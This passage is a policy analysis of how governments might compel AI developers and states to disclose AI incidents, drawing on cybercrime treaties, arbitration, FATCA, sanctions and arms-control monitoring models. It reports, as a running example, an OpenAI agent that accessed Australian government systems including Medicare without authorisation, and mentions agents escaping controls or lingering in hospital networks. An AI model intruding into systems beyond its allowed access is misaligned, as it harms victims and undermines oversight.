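Criminal investigators have long faced this problem, because a company in one country often holds evidence of a crime in another. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, addresses it through production orders. Article 18 requires each member to let its authorities order a person or company on its territory to submit specified computer data. The order covers data that the person or company possesses or controls, even if it is stored on a server abroad.

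Australia and the United States are both members. If Australian police wanted OpenAI's logs, they could proceed as follows:

1. They ask the United States to have the logs preserved, for at least 60 days, so that nobody deletes them in the meantime.
2. They send a formal request that describes the suspected offence and the data they need.
3. American authorities obtain an order against OpenAI under American law.
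4. OpenAI gives the logs to those authorities, which pass them to Australia.

The company takes orders from its own government, so Australia never has to enforce one in California. But the convention is for criminal investigations, and the crime of illegal access requires intent. The Australian government has been considering whether the intrusion broke Australian law, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI says the intrusion was accidental. Police may look for evidence of intent, but the United States could easily turn down a request that was really a safety inquiry. It may also refuse if it believes that helping would prejudice its security or other essential interests, and Australia could not challenge that refusal in court without American agreement.

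Since January 2024, a faster procedure has allowed Australian authorities to send orders in serious criminal cases directly to American service providers. It comes from an agreement based on an American law, the CLOUD Act. However, the orders may not target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States. Australian authorities could therefore obtain data from the account of an Australian suspect who used ChatGPT to plan a fraud, but not OpenAI's own records of what its agent did.

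Governments could adapt the Budapest model to AI by removing the link to crime. Each member would give a regulator the power to order developers on its territory to hand over safety information, and would have to use that power when another member reported an incident. Members could then obtain test results even if the model had harmed nobody. The arrangement would work only if the United States and China joined, and if members could refuse requests only on grounds narrower than "essential interests".

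### Contracts with binding arbitration

A company can also consent to a procedure without waiting for its government. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the Accord published their findings. The brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs and ensure that the suppliers could afford them.

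The Accord was a contract, unlike most corporate promises about working conditions. A committee of brands and unions considered disputes first, and either side could then go to binding arbitration. Courts in a brand's home country could enforce the award under the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges its members, including the United States and China, to enforce foreign arbitral awards.

The unions used the clause twice, bringing cases in 2016 against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers meet repair deadlines and had not helped to make the repairs affordable. In September 2017 the arbitrators decided that the claims could go ahead and that the brands' names would stay confidential. Both brands then settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories.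 The arbitrators therefore never ruled on whether the brands had broken the Accord, but the unions obtained money for repairs within about eighteen months of their first filing, without needing any government's agreement.

AI companies' commitments lack such a clause. Under the French-led statement of November, OpenAI promised more information sharing, but Australia cannot enforce that promise. If OpenAI had instead signed a contract with the Australian government saying that it "shall notify" Canberra within 72 hours of discovering an intrusion, Australia could have started arbitration on 16 August, provided it knew of the breach. It would not have had to attribute the agent's conduct to the United States, prove that any American official knew, or find a treaty that both countries had joined. Arbitrators could have asked OpenAI for the logs, drawn inferences from a refusal and awarded damages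 that an American court could enforce against the company.

Someone would need to be entitled to use the clause. The brands in Bangladesh made their promises to unions whose members worked in the factories, whereas the White House Accord gives no outside party a right to complain. A government, a hospital network or an insurer could hold that right.

Persuading companies to sign would be harder. The clothing brands acted after a disaster, under intense public pressure. AI developers face less pressure, but they want government customers, so Australia could put the clause in its contracts for AI services. A rich company might still pay damages rather than release its logs. A court can also refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy, and an American judge might well refuse if the award required OpenAI to disclose information that American security law protects.

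### How the United States made foreign banks report

A country with a large enough market can make it very expensive for foreign companies to refuse to hand over information, even when their home country's laws forbid disclosure. In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) to find money that American taxpayers held abroad. Under the act, foreign banks were to identify their American customers and report their accounts. If a bank declined, anyone paying it certain income from the United States, such as interest or dividends, had to withhold 30%. Few international banks could do without American investments when withholding began in July 2014.

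Many banks could not comply without breaking their own countries' privacy or bank secrecy laws, so their governments negotiated agreements with Washington. Under the most common type, domestic law requires a bank to report to its own tax authority, which forwards the data to the United States. More than a hundred jurisdictions reached agreements. A threat against companies thus led to a network of treaties much like the Budapest model, although the United States sends back less information than it receives.

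An AI version of FATCA could put a charge on payments to developers that refused to report incidents, or bar those developers from public contracts. But with FATCA, the country that wanted the information also had the dominant financial market. The leading AI developers, however, are in the United States and China, and Australia is a small market that a developer could afford to leave. The answers to the EU's August requests suggest that it might manage this alone. Australia would do better to act with other governments, such as those that signed September's call for control of frontier models, so that a developer that refused one government would lose access to all their markets.

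FATCA also required information that was simple to define. A bank knows who holds an account and how much is in it, and both sides understand what "account holder" and "balance" mean. "Serious incident" is much vaguer, and a developer facing a large charge would have good reason to read it narrowly.

### Blocking statutes, export controls and trade secrets

A developer may say that its own country's law bars it from handing over the information. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, has the broadest rule of this kind. Under Article 36, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a business up to 5 million yuan and close it. If the EU's AI Office demanded test results from a Chinese developer and Beijing withheld approval, the developer would have to risk either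 a fine in Europe or punishment at home, and most would obey Beijing. The law does allow Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties, so an agreement with China could make such disclosures possible.

France has had a similar statute since 1968. As amended in 1980, it forbids people to disclose economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty provides otherwise. Offenders face up to six months in prison. French courts have very rarely convicted anyone, and the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that the statute did not stop American judges from ordering French companies to produce documents. The statute would apply to an Australian request to the French developer Mistral, but not to a request from the EU, because the AI Act is part of French law. Blocking statutes thus work best where the home government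 intends to enforce them.

US export controls raise a different problem, because sending controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export, even by email. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the controls, but in May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. The controls also cover technology for building intrusion software, which might include a detailed log of how an agent broke into a network. But the rules contain exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, so they should not stop a developer from warning a victim. A developer could more credibly cite them as a reason not to hand over the model or a complete account of its attack methods.

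Trade secrecy is probably the weakest of these objections when only a regulator will see the information. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for not distinguishing between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to an authority. Publication could let a competitor copy a product, but officials under a duty of secrecy pose a much smaller risk. The July rules reduce that risk further by requiring outside experts to have adequate security and allowing the Commission to dismiss any who do not. A developer could reasonably insist on similar protection before giving information to Australia.

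Courts also hesitate to control a company's conduct worldwide. In April 2024 Australia's online safety regulator obtained a temporary order requiring X, formerly Twitter, to hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from all its users, including those outside Australia. The following month a Federal Court judge declined to extend the order, partly because it would let one country decide what people in all the others could see. An order to give information to an Australian regulator interferes less with other countries, but an Australian order to stop training a model in Texas would face the same objection.

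### What Australia's inquiry could require of OpenAI

In September, the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe* (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who flew to Sydney and apologised at a hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

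The committee could not have forced Altman to come, because Parliament cannot enforce a summons in California. Within Australia, Parliament can summon people, demand documents and punish a refusal as contempt. The committee could have questioned OpenAI's employees there, but they probably don't hold the logs. Even in Australia the penalties are modest. A company can be fined at most A$25,000, while OpenAI says it is spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing its records for similar incidents.

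The hearing still produced some useful answers. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data in at least five Australian government websites, and Kwon told the committee that the company had found no others. He said the company had delayed its warning because it wanted to understand the facts first, but he now thought it better to warn people with partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach by itself. An earlier Senate committee had less success. In 2024 it complained of AI companies' "disappointing avoidance" of its questions, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. Public anger over Medicare probably explains the difference more than any change in the law does. The committee that questioned Kwon did not get the logs and had no independent way to test what he said.

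Parliament had more success getting information from its own government. On 23 November, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator's request, Information Age reports. They show that OpenAI had sent its warning to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, where staff first noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident only nine days after the email. A deadline for developers would not have prevented that part of the delay, so a reporting law should also name an office that reads its messages at night and at weekends.

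The Australian government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and is considering mandatory incident reports, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. Australia has already demanded safety information from an American company. In 2023 its online safety regulator demanded that Twitter explain how it dealt with child sexual abuse material, and fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer properly. X argued that the demand had lapsed when Twitter merged into X, but the Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024. An AI law could similarly require any developer that serves Australians to preserve its logs after an incident and answer a regulator's questions by a fixed date. If a developer failed to comply and refused to pay a fine, Australia could pursue its local assets and revenue, but American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' fines.

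## Making refusal costly

A fine threatens a company's revenue, but a government that refuses to hand over information is harder to punish. Suppose Australia won its imagined case against Japan, but Japan still sent no delegation and answered no questions. The ICJ could find that Japan had broken another obligation, but it cannot fine a state or seize its property. Any penalty would have to come from the Security Council, Australia, other treaty members, or banks and companies that prefer to avoid a country in breach of its obligations.

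### The Security Council

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and the Council may then recommend or order measures. The Council has never ordered measures under this article.

Nicaragua came closest to getting the UN Security Council to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In June 1986 the ICJ held that the United States had broken international law by arming the Contras and mining Nicaraguan harbours, and that it owed compensation. The United States had stopped taking part in the case and rejected the judgment. That October, eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from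 votes under Article 94, which covers enforcement of ICJ judgments. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991 without having received the compensation.

The Council can help when no permanent member objects. In 1994 the ICJ awarded the Aouzou Strip, a desert border area, to Chad. According to Webb's *Patience and Perseverance*, Libya at first rejected the ruling and reportedly reinforced its troops, but then negotiated a withdrawal. The Council sent observers, who confirmed in May that the troops had left.

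The Council went much further with Iraq after the Gulf War. In April 1991 it gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear material, and kept an oil embargo in place until Iraq had disarmed. On paper, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere. Iraq declared chemical weapons and missiles but denied having a biological weapons programme. It did not admit producing biological agents until July 1995, after inspectors had traced its huge imports of the material used to grow bacteria. A few weeks later, when the official who had run the programme defected to Jordan, Iraq also admitted loading the agents into weapons.

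It thus took more than four years of an embargo that ruined Iraq's economy to obtain a fairly basic fact, and even then much of the information came from the inspectors' own research and a defector. American officials had also said that sanctions would stay while Saddam Hussein remained in power, so Iraq could not count on relief if it told the truth. Few penalties will be heavier, but this one was badly designed to obtain information because disclosure did not clearly end it.

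### Countermeasures

Australia could also act without anyone's approval. It could take lawful but unfriendly measures, such as cancelling a ministerial visit or ending a voluntary exchange of test results. It could also take countermeasures, which means suspending one of its own obligations to Japan until Japan complies. Countermeasures would be unlawful if Japan had not breached its own obligation first.

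Arbitrators in a 1978 dispute between France and the United States held that a state may take countermeasures while it is still trying to arrange a settlement. France had stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by moving to bar some French flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators held that this response was not clearly disproportionate.

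The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the limits:

- The injured state must first ask the other to comply, and must normally give notice of its measures and offer to negotiate.
- The measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- They may not involve force, or breach fundamental human rights or the inviolability of embassies.
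- They must stop if the breach has ended and a court with power to bind both sides is considering the dispute.

The proportionality test is hard to meet. In the Danube dam case, the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia could not respond to Hungary's breach of their treaty by taking most of the river's water for itself.

A state that takes countermeasures risks being wrong about the law. If Australia suspended a treaty obligation because the United States had failed to warn it about the Medicare portal, and a tribunal later found no duty to warn, Australia would be the only state in breach. Countermeasures also favour the stronger state. The United States could hurt Australia far more by suspending cooperation than Australia could hurt the United States. The ILC left open whether states that have not been injured themselves may take countermeasures too.

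### Losing the benefits of a treaty

A treaty can reduce these risks by specifying in advance what a member loses if it defaults. Without such a clause, the general law of treaties lets the other members suspend the treaty only for a material breach, and they may disagree over whether a late report qualifies.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a clause of this kind. In April 2008 its compliance committee found that Greece's system for measuring its greenhouse gas emissions did not meet the required standard, and it suspended Greece from the protocol's emissions trading. Greece repaired the system and regained its right to trade that November.

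The wildlife trade convention, CITES, uses a similar penalty on a larger scale. Its members must report each year on their trade in protected species. If a member misses three years in a row without a good reason, the convention's standing committee can recommend that all other members stop authorising trade in those species with it. According to CITES's *Submission of Annual Reports* (2025), the committee gave eleven members a 60-day warning in November 2023, and eight sent their missing reports in time. The secretariat announced suspensions for the other three on 12 January 2024. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines sent its reports and had its suspension lifted the same day, and Brunei followed on 27 February, which meant that ten of the eleven had reported within four months of the warning.

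Somalia was the exception, and was one of five countries still under suspension a year later. Afghanistan had been suspended since 2013. A country that exports few protected species, or barely has a working wildlife agency, may not respond to this threat. CITES noted in a document from around 2019 that, for the first time, no member had missed three consecutive reports, although three older suspensions remained. By early 2025, seven more members had missed three in a row.

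The eleven members in the 2023 group had ignored an ordinary deadline for three years, so their quick response suggests that the threat mattered, though the reminders the secretariat sent with it may also have helped. The reports also contain trade statistics, which members lose little by revealing. CITES is therefore good evidence that a suspension can make a slow ministry file overdue reports, but much weaker evidence that it could force the disclosure of secrets.

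### Public listing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, can damage a country's economy by putting it on a public "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to fix them. Listing brings no formal restrictions, but foreign banks may decide that customers in a listed country are no longer worth the cost of the extra checks.

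The best-known estimate of the damage comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). It covers 81 mainly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which FATF had listed between 2000 and 2017. Kida and Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 10.5), or 4.8 per cent when they looked only at the quarters immediately around the listing. Listings made up only 0.7 per cent of their observations, and several earlier studies had found small effects or none.

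*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer study for the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and finds that only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss returns after a country leaves the list. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that the effect is hard to measure because FATF lists countries for weak controls, which may drive investors away even without a listing and so make listing look more harmful than it is. Banks may also pull out during the long evaluation before listing, which would hide part of the harm. The smaller estimate is probably safer to plan with, since the study takes more care to separate the effect of listing from what came before it.

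Neither study shows that listing reduces money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge this about their own. Lost capital measures the penalty, but a government designing an AI treaty wants to know how other governments respond to that penalty. FATF has listed Türkiye and South Africa, both large economies, but it did not list the United States after rating it non-compliant in 2016 on rules for identifying who owns companies.

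### How often states obey courts

Studies of final judgments usually find high compliance. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* covers 29 rulings by the ICJ and its predecessor up to 2007. Both sides carried out 25 of them, and another three after an appeal. Jones (2014), in *Why Comply*, examined the ICJ's judgments on the merits since the Nicaragua case and found no state that had openly and persistently defied one.

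These numbers should be discounted somewhat. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) reports legal scholar Yuval Shany's objection that states may bring only the disputes that are easy to resolve. For example, two governments that want to settle a border may be happy to let judges take the blame for where it is drawn. Jones's study also covers a period that begins just after the most famous act of defiance, and it leaves out interim orders.

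Compliance looks worse in more recent cases. Webb examined 20 final ICJ judgments from roughly the past decade. She counts five with full compliance, four with partial compliance, four with none and five that imposed no obligation, which leaves two unclassified. States fully complied with fewer than 40 per cent of the 13 classified judgments that required them to do something. Her categories are open to argument. For example, she counts Australia's whaling victory over Japan as a failure because Japan ended the programme the Court had condemned but replaced it with a new one. A judgment for Australia against Japan about AI could have the same result.

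A government may also be unable to comply even if it wants to. In 2004 the ICJ told the United States to review the convictions of Mexican prisoners whom police had not informed of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to carry out the judgment, but the US Supreme Court held that the judgment was not directly enforceable and that the president could not make it enforceable. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, in 2008. An ICJ order requiring the United States to produce OpenAI's logs could fail in the same way unless Congress had already given some agency the power to demand them.

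The law of the sea has the best compliance record. Webb finds that states appear to have complied with 14 of the 15 final rulings she lists from the law of the sea tribunal and arbitral tribunals. But in at least two of the 14, the tribunal ordered nothing, because it lacked jurisdiction or the dispute had already ended. Webb suggests that many of the disputes were technical and concerned a single issue, such as a boundary or the release of a ship. Russia boycotted the arbitration over its seizure of the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise*, but after the arbitrators awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million, it agreed to a settlement in 2019.

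The exception is the South China Sea award of July 2016. The arbitrators rejected China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of that sea and found that it had violated Philippine rights. China's foreign ministry called the award "null and void". The Philippines could not use Article 94, which covers only ICJ judgments, and China would have had a veto anyway. Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president two weeks before the ruling, set it aside to improve relations with Beijing, and his successor has relied on it again. China has sometimes let Filipino fishers return to Scarborough Shoal, but in 2023 the Philippine coastguard had to cut away a 300-metre floating barrier there. This case is more informative than the other 14 for a dispute about a strategic AI capability, because the stakes and the respondent are similar.

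Interim orders have a poorer compliance record, and a government that needs information quickly would ask for one. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) puts non-compliance at about 50 per cent of cases since 2001, and *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* gives a similar figure and finds that compliance is declining. Many of these orders concern wars. In March 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and in April 2026 AP reported that Russia was still attacking. An order to stop fighting requires much more of a government than an order to attend a meeting, so the average is a poor guide to how Japan would treat an order to hold talks about software.

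According to Völkerrechtsblog, however, states have always complied when the ICJ ordered them to report on what they had done. Myanmar filed twelve reports on its treatment of the Rohingya, totaling almost 1,600 pages, but the same article counts it among the states that disobeyed the order itself. So Australia could expect Japan to file its reports, but they might not contain anything useful.

A rule in force since February 2026 makes an empty report slightly more embarrassing by requiring the Court to publish the reports it orders, or parts of them, unless a party objects and the Court decides otherwise. Neither side objected when the Court published Myanmar's. Japan might well object to publishing an account of how an AI agent escaped its controls. The Court has never published written pleadings over a party's express objection, and it may treat compliance reports the same way.

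### Which treaties produce results

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on treaty design. It reviews 224 quantitative studies and combines the results of the 82 better ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security mostly did not.

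Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, which let a court, committee or other authority impose a specific consequence, were associated with better results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, adds that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules showed no such association. This is bad news for most existing AI statements, which rely almost entirely on transparency. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also seemed to do better. *Do International Treaties Work*, a Nautilus interview about the findings, gives fewer than about five countries as an example of a small group.

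Selection could explain much of this. Governments accept penalties most readily in treaties they already intend to obey, so enforcement may be a sign of commitment rather than its cause. Treaties without penalties attract governments that don't intend to obey. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, which may explain why some of these treaties appear to make matters worse. The review also found larger effects when studies measured from signature than when they measured from entry into force. It explains this by arguing that negotiating and signing change how governments behave, but governments may also sign after they have already decided to change.

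Enforcement may still help, but adding a penalty clause to an AI treaty would probably raise compliance by less than the comparison suggests, and might keep out the states whose information the others most want.

### When a state would disclose

A simple model helps to compare these tools. A state discloses if

*C < p × F + V*

where *C* is what disclosure costs it, *p* is the chance that others find it in default, *F* is the penalty if they do, and *V* is the value of the information it would lose in return for refusing. The cost includes embarrassment and any secrets revealed. The numbers below are invented for illustration, in millions of dollars.

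| | Minor incident | Strategic capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of disclosure (*C*) | 10 | 2,000 |
| Chance of being found in default (*p*) | 50% | 10% |
| Penalty (*F*) | 12 | 3,000 |
| Information lost (*V*) | 6 | 100 |
| Expected cost of refusing (*p × F + V*) | 12 | 400 |
| Result | Discloses | Refuses |

The minor incident resembles the Medicare intrusion. The victim may discover it on its own, so the chance of exposure is fairly high. The state would lose 10 by disclosing and avoid a penalty worth only 6, but it discloses because it also wants other members' incident reports. If an independent expert read the logs and kept most of them confidential, the loss might fall to 5, and the penalty would then be enough by itself to make the state disclose.

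The strategic capability could be a model that breaks into well-defended military networks. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, even a penalty 250 times as large would not make the state disclose it. The penalty would have to exceed 19,000. If inspectors or whistleblowers raised the chance of detection above about 63 per cent, the existing penalty of 3,000 would be enough. If the state had a veto and faced only reputational damage of, say, 200, it would refuse even if everyone knew it was not complying. But if the request were more modest and the state only had to let an expert confirm that certain safeguards were running, its loss from complying might drop to 300, and it would agree.

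| Term | What changes it |
|---|---|
| Cost of disclosure | Sealed filings, trusted experts and narrower requests lower it |
| Chance of being found in default | Fixed deadlines, inspections, whistleblowers and published compliance reports raise it |
| Penalty | Security Council measures, countermeasures, trade suspensions and public listing raise it; a veto can remove most of it |
| Information lost | Sharing reports only with members that submit their own raises it |

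The model simplifies by assuming that the government has the information, that its disclosure is honest and complete, and that the penalty ends once the information arrives. Iraq had reason to doubt the last assumption. It is also hard to predict how a government will respond to a penalty of a given size. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (2025) covers 37 studies and begins by noting that almost four decades of research have produced no consensus on what makes sanctions succeed.

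### What the penalty could be in AI

Cutting off access to advanced chips is the heaviest penalty available, and the United States has the most control over the supply. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and a Dutch company supplies the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. The United States could threaten to cut off Japan or Britain, but a country like Australia has no chip supply to withhold. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off the United States, though both depend on it for their security.

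China already faces American export controls on advanced chips, so threatening new ones would put less pressure on it than on a country with full access. Offering to relax them in return for safety information might achieve more. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. Its contributors come largely from Chinese institutions and companies, which have an interest in that conclusion, but the point about cooperation is plausible. A government that restricts chips to slow a rival will struggle to persuade the rival that it would restore supply in return for a test report.

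More governments can restrict market access. The EU can already fine developers, and the governments that signed September's call for control of frontier models could together deny public contracts to companies from a state that ignored its reporting duties. Denying contracts would punish developers for their government's refusal, even if they had wanted to cooperate. A ban on services from one country could also lead to a WTO complaint, although the governments imposing it would probably invoke the security exceptions. Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* proposes a more precise target, arguing that a company that develops AI unlawfully in one country should not be able to profit from it in another. This would need international oversight, it argues, because no single regulator can check a developer's work everywhere.

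A public list modelled on FATF's would be cheaper to set up, but AI buyers lack the banks' legal reason to avoid listed countries. Banks avoid grey-listed countries partly because their regulators can fine them for handling criminal money. A hospital that buys an AI service from a country with poor incident reporting runs no such legal risk today. Governments could create that risk by requiring extra checks on AI services from listed countries, or by making buyers liable for skipping such checks.

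Testing services give smaller powers some influence. Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled evaluators, and a government without its own would lose useful information if Britain stopped sharing test results. The United States would lose less because it has its own evaluators and most of the leading developers. Withdrawing tests could also make AI less safe, since an untested model may harm the country imposing the penalty as well as its target.

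Withholding other members' incident reports is probably the best penalty for ordinary cases. Members lose little by doing so, each controls its own reports, and they can restore access on the day a missing report arrives, as CITES did for Saint Vincent. But the penalty would hurt some countries more than others. Most serious incidents involve American or Chinese developers, so Australia would lose a great deal if it were cut off, while the United States could still learn much from companies on its own territory. Australia and other governments could give the United States more to lose by pooling reports from hospitals, banks and public agencies about what American AI agents did on their systems, including incidents the developers had missed.

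Members should suspend only the routine exchange of reports with a state that refuses to cooperate. If an AI agent is still inside a hospital's network, the hospital needs to know immediately, even if its government is three years late with its own reports. Failing to tell it could also breach the duty to warn recognised in the Corfu Channel case, and countermeasures cannot excuse a breach of fundamental human rights.

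## Whether rival powers would accept compulsory procedures

Suspending trade and withholding incident reports work only against states that have agreed to these measures in a treaty. The agreement of the United States and China matters most, and neither has accepted a compulsory procedure on AI. Whether they ever would depends largely on how much a government reveals when it lets a rival check what it is doing.

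### The incentives of Washington and Beijing

Before the United States and China agreed in September to set up an incident channel, the London think tank Chatham House judged enforceable agreements on AI "politically untenable" for both. It argued that the United States has no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, which it currently prefers not to do, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It also said that each country fears the other will reach superintelligence first and gain an insurmountable advantage. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by The Straits Times before the Shenzhen talks, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

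American law can require OpenAI to report to the US government, but it has far less hold over a developer in China, so American officials need Beijing's cooperation to learn about Chinese failures. China objects to sharing model weights and training methods, but a government can report an incident without sharing either.

Chatham House expects that a crisis could change both positions, once doing nothing is clearly worse for leaders than coordinating. The past summer's incidents seem to have been too small to have this effect, since they led to statements and an unfinished channel but no binding duty. Chatham House would have been too pessimistic if Washington and Beijing accepted even a narrow compulsory clause without a disaster.

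### How monitoring can defeat an agreement

A more general argument for refusal doesn't depend on who governs either country. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would help their own side in a conflict. This is their explanation for why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though arming is expensive, both sides should gain from a limit, and inspections could catch cheating.

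In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Each period has four steps:

1. The monitoring state offers a settlement of whatever the two dispute, or takes a costly action such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms. The investment may or may not succeed in that period.
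4. The monitoring state may detect an investment that has not yet succeeded, and is more likely to do so if the other state is open.

Without a deal, the second state arms and the first may respond with an arms race or a war. Under a deal, the second state refrains in return for better offers, which it loses if it is caught. It has no reason to cheat secretly if

*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, *G* is how much better off the state would be after succeeding than after being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. On the left, *S* is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. The cheating state loses that reward if its effort comes to light, either because it succeeds or because monitoring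 detects it first, with probability *τ*. *δ* is the weight both states give to the next period compared with this one.

This condition sets a minimum for *τ*. With the invented values *S* = 0.35, *G* = 4, *k* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.9, monitoring has to detect a secret effort about 38 per cent of the time if the effort has a 5 per cent chance of success per period. If the chance of success rises to 8 per cent and nothing else changes, the minimum rises to about 73 per cent.

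There is also a maximum that a state will reveal. The more it reveals, the better its rival would do in a conflict, and beyond some point the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if the minimum is no higher than this maximum. In the model, the two states could always reach a deal if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

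Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit their model well. In Iraq after the Gulf War, the office that concealed weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it could reveal how to overthrow him. The United States was supporting his opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after suspending its programmes. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies Britain had. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for variety, not at random, so the cases cannot show how often the trade-off is the main obstacle. If rivals regularly refused checks that revealed only whether they were complying, the trade-off could not explain those refusals.

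### Where AI fits the model

This trade-off would be severe for a ban on training certain models. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one training a permitted model, and it may also hold customers' data and the developer's other products. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar importance, because warships are large and easy to tell from civilian ships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related problem: states want to restrain a military technology without giving up its civilian uses.

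The model makes a ban look easier to police than it would be, because it assumes that everyone learns of new arms as soon as they are developed, since their owner wants to bargain with them. But a government with an AI system that can break into foreign networks has good reason to hide it, since a rival that knew about the system could fix the flaws it exploits.

Information about an accident fits the model less well. Suppose an American company's agent enters a Chinese hospital's network. The hospital may find the intrusion in its own records, without an inspection. China then wants to know whether the agent is still running and whether the US government sent it. The United States wants China to believe that it was an accident, but a guilty government would also claim that. If independent experts could check the logs, a true denial would be more credible. The model leaves out this benefit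 to the state under examination because it assumes that a state can already reveal any information that helps it.

Each country would also risk different secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer in an open society where civilian firms with no security role own the relevant sites. The leading American developers are private companies, but some also work for the armed forces. China is more secretive, so it would probably give away more by admitting inspectors, as the Soviet Union would have during the Cold War. Chinese leaders might therefore think an American proposal for equal inspections favors the United States.

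### Leaving after an unwelcome case

Even a government that accepts a compulsory procedure may withdraw when a rival uses it. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the ICJ over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In June the Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory. France stayed away from the hearings and kept testing, and in January 1974 it ended its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. France later announced it would move its tests underground, and in December the Court found that it had nothing left to decide.

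In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the United States tried to avoid it by excluding disputes with Central American states from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, with immediate effect. The Court held it to the six months' notice it had promised in 1946. The United States withdrew from the proceedings in January 1985, and in October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance altogether. Britain narrowed the terms of its acceptance in February 2017, less than five months after it won the Marshall Islands case. Pakistan and India, which the Marshall Islands had also sued, replaced their declarations in 2017 and 2019 respectively.

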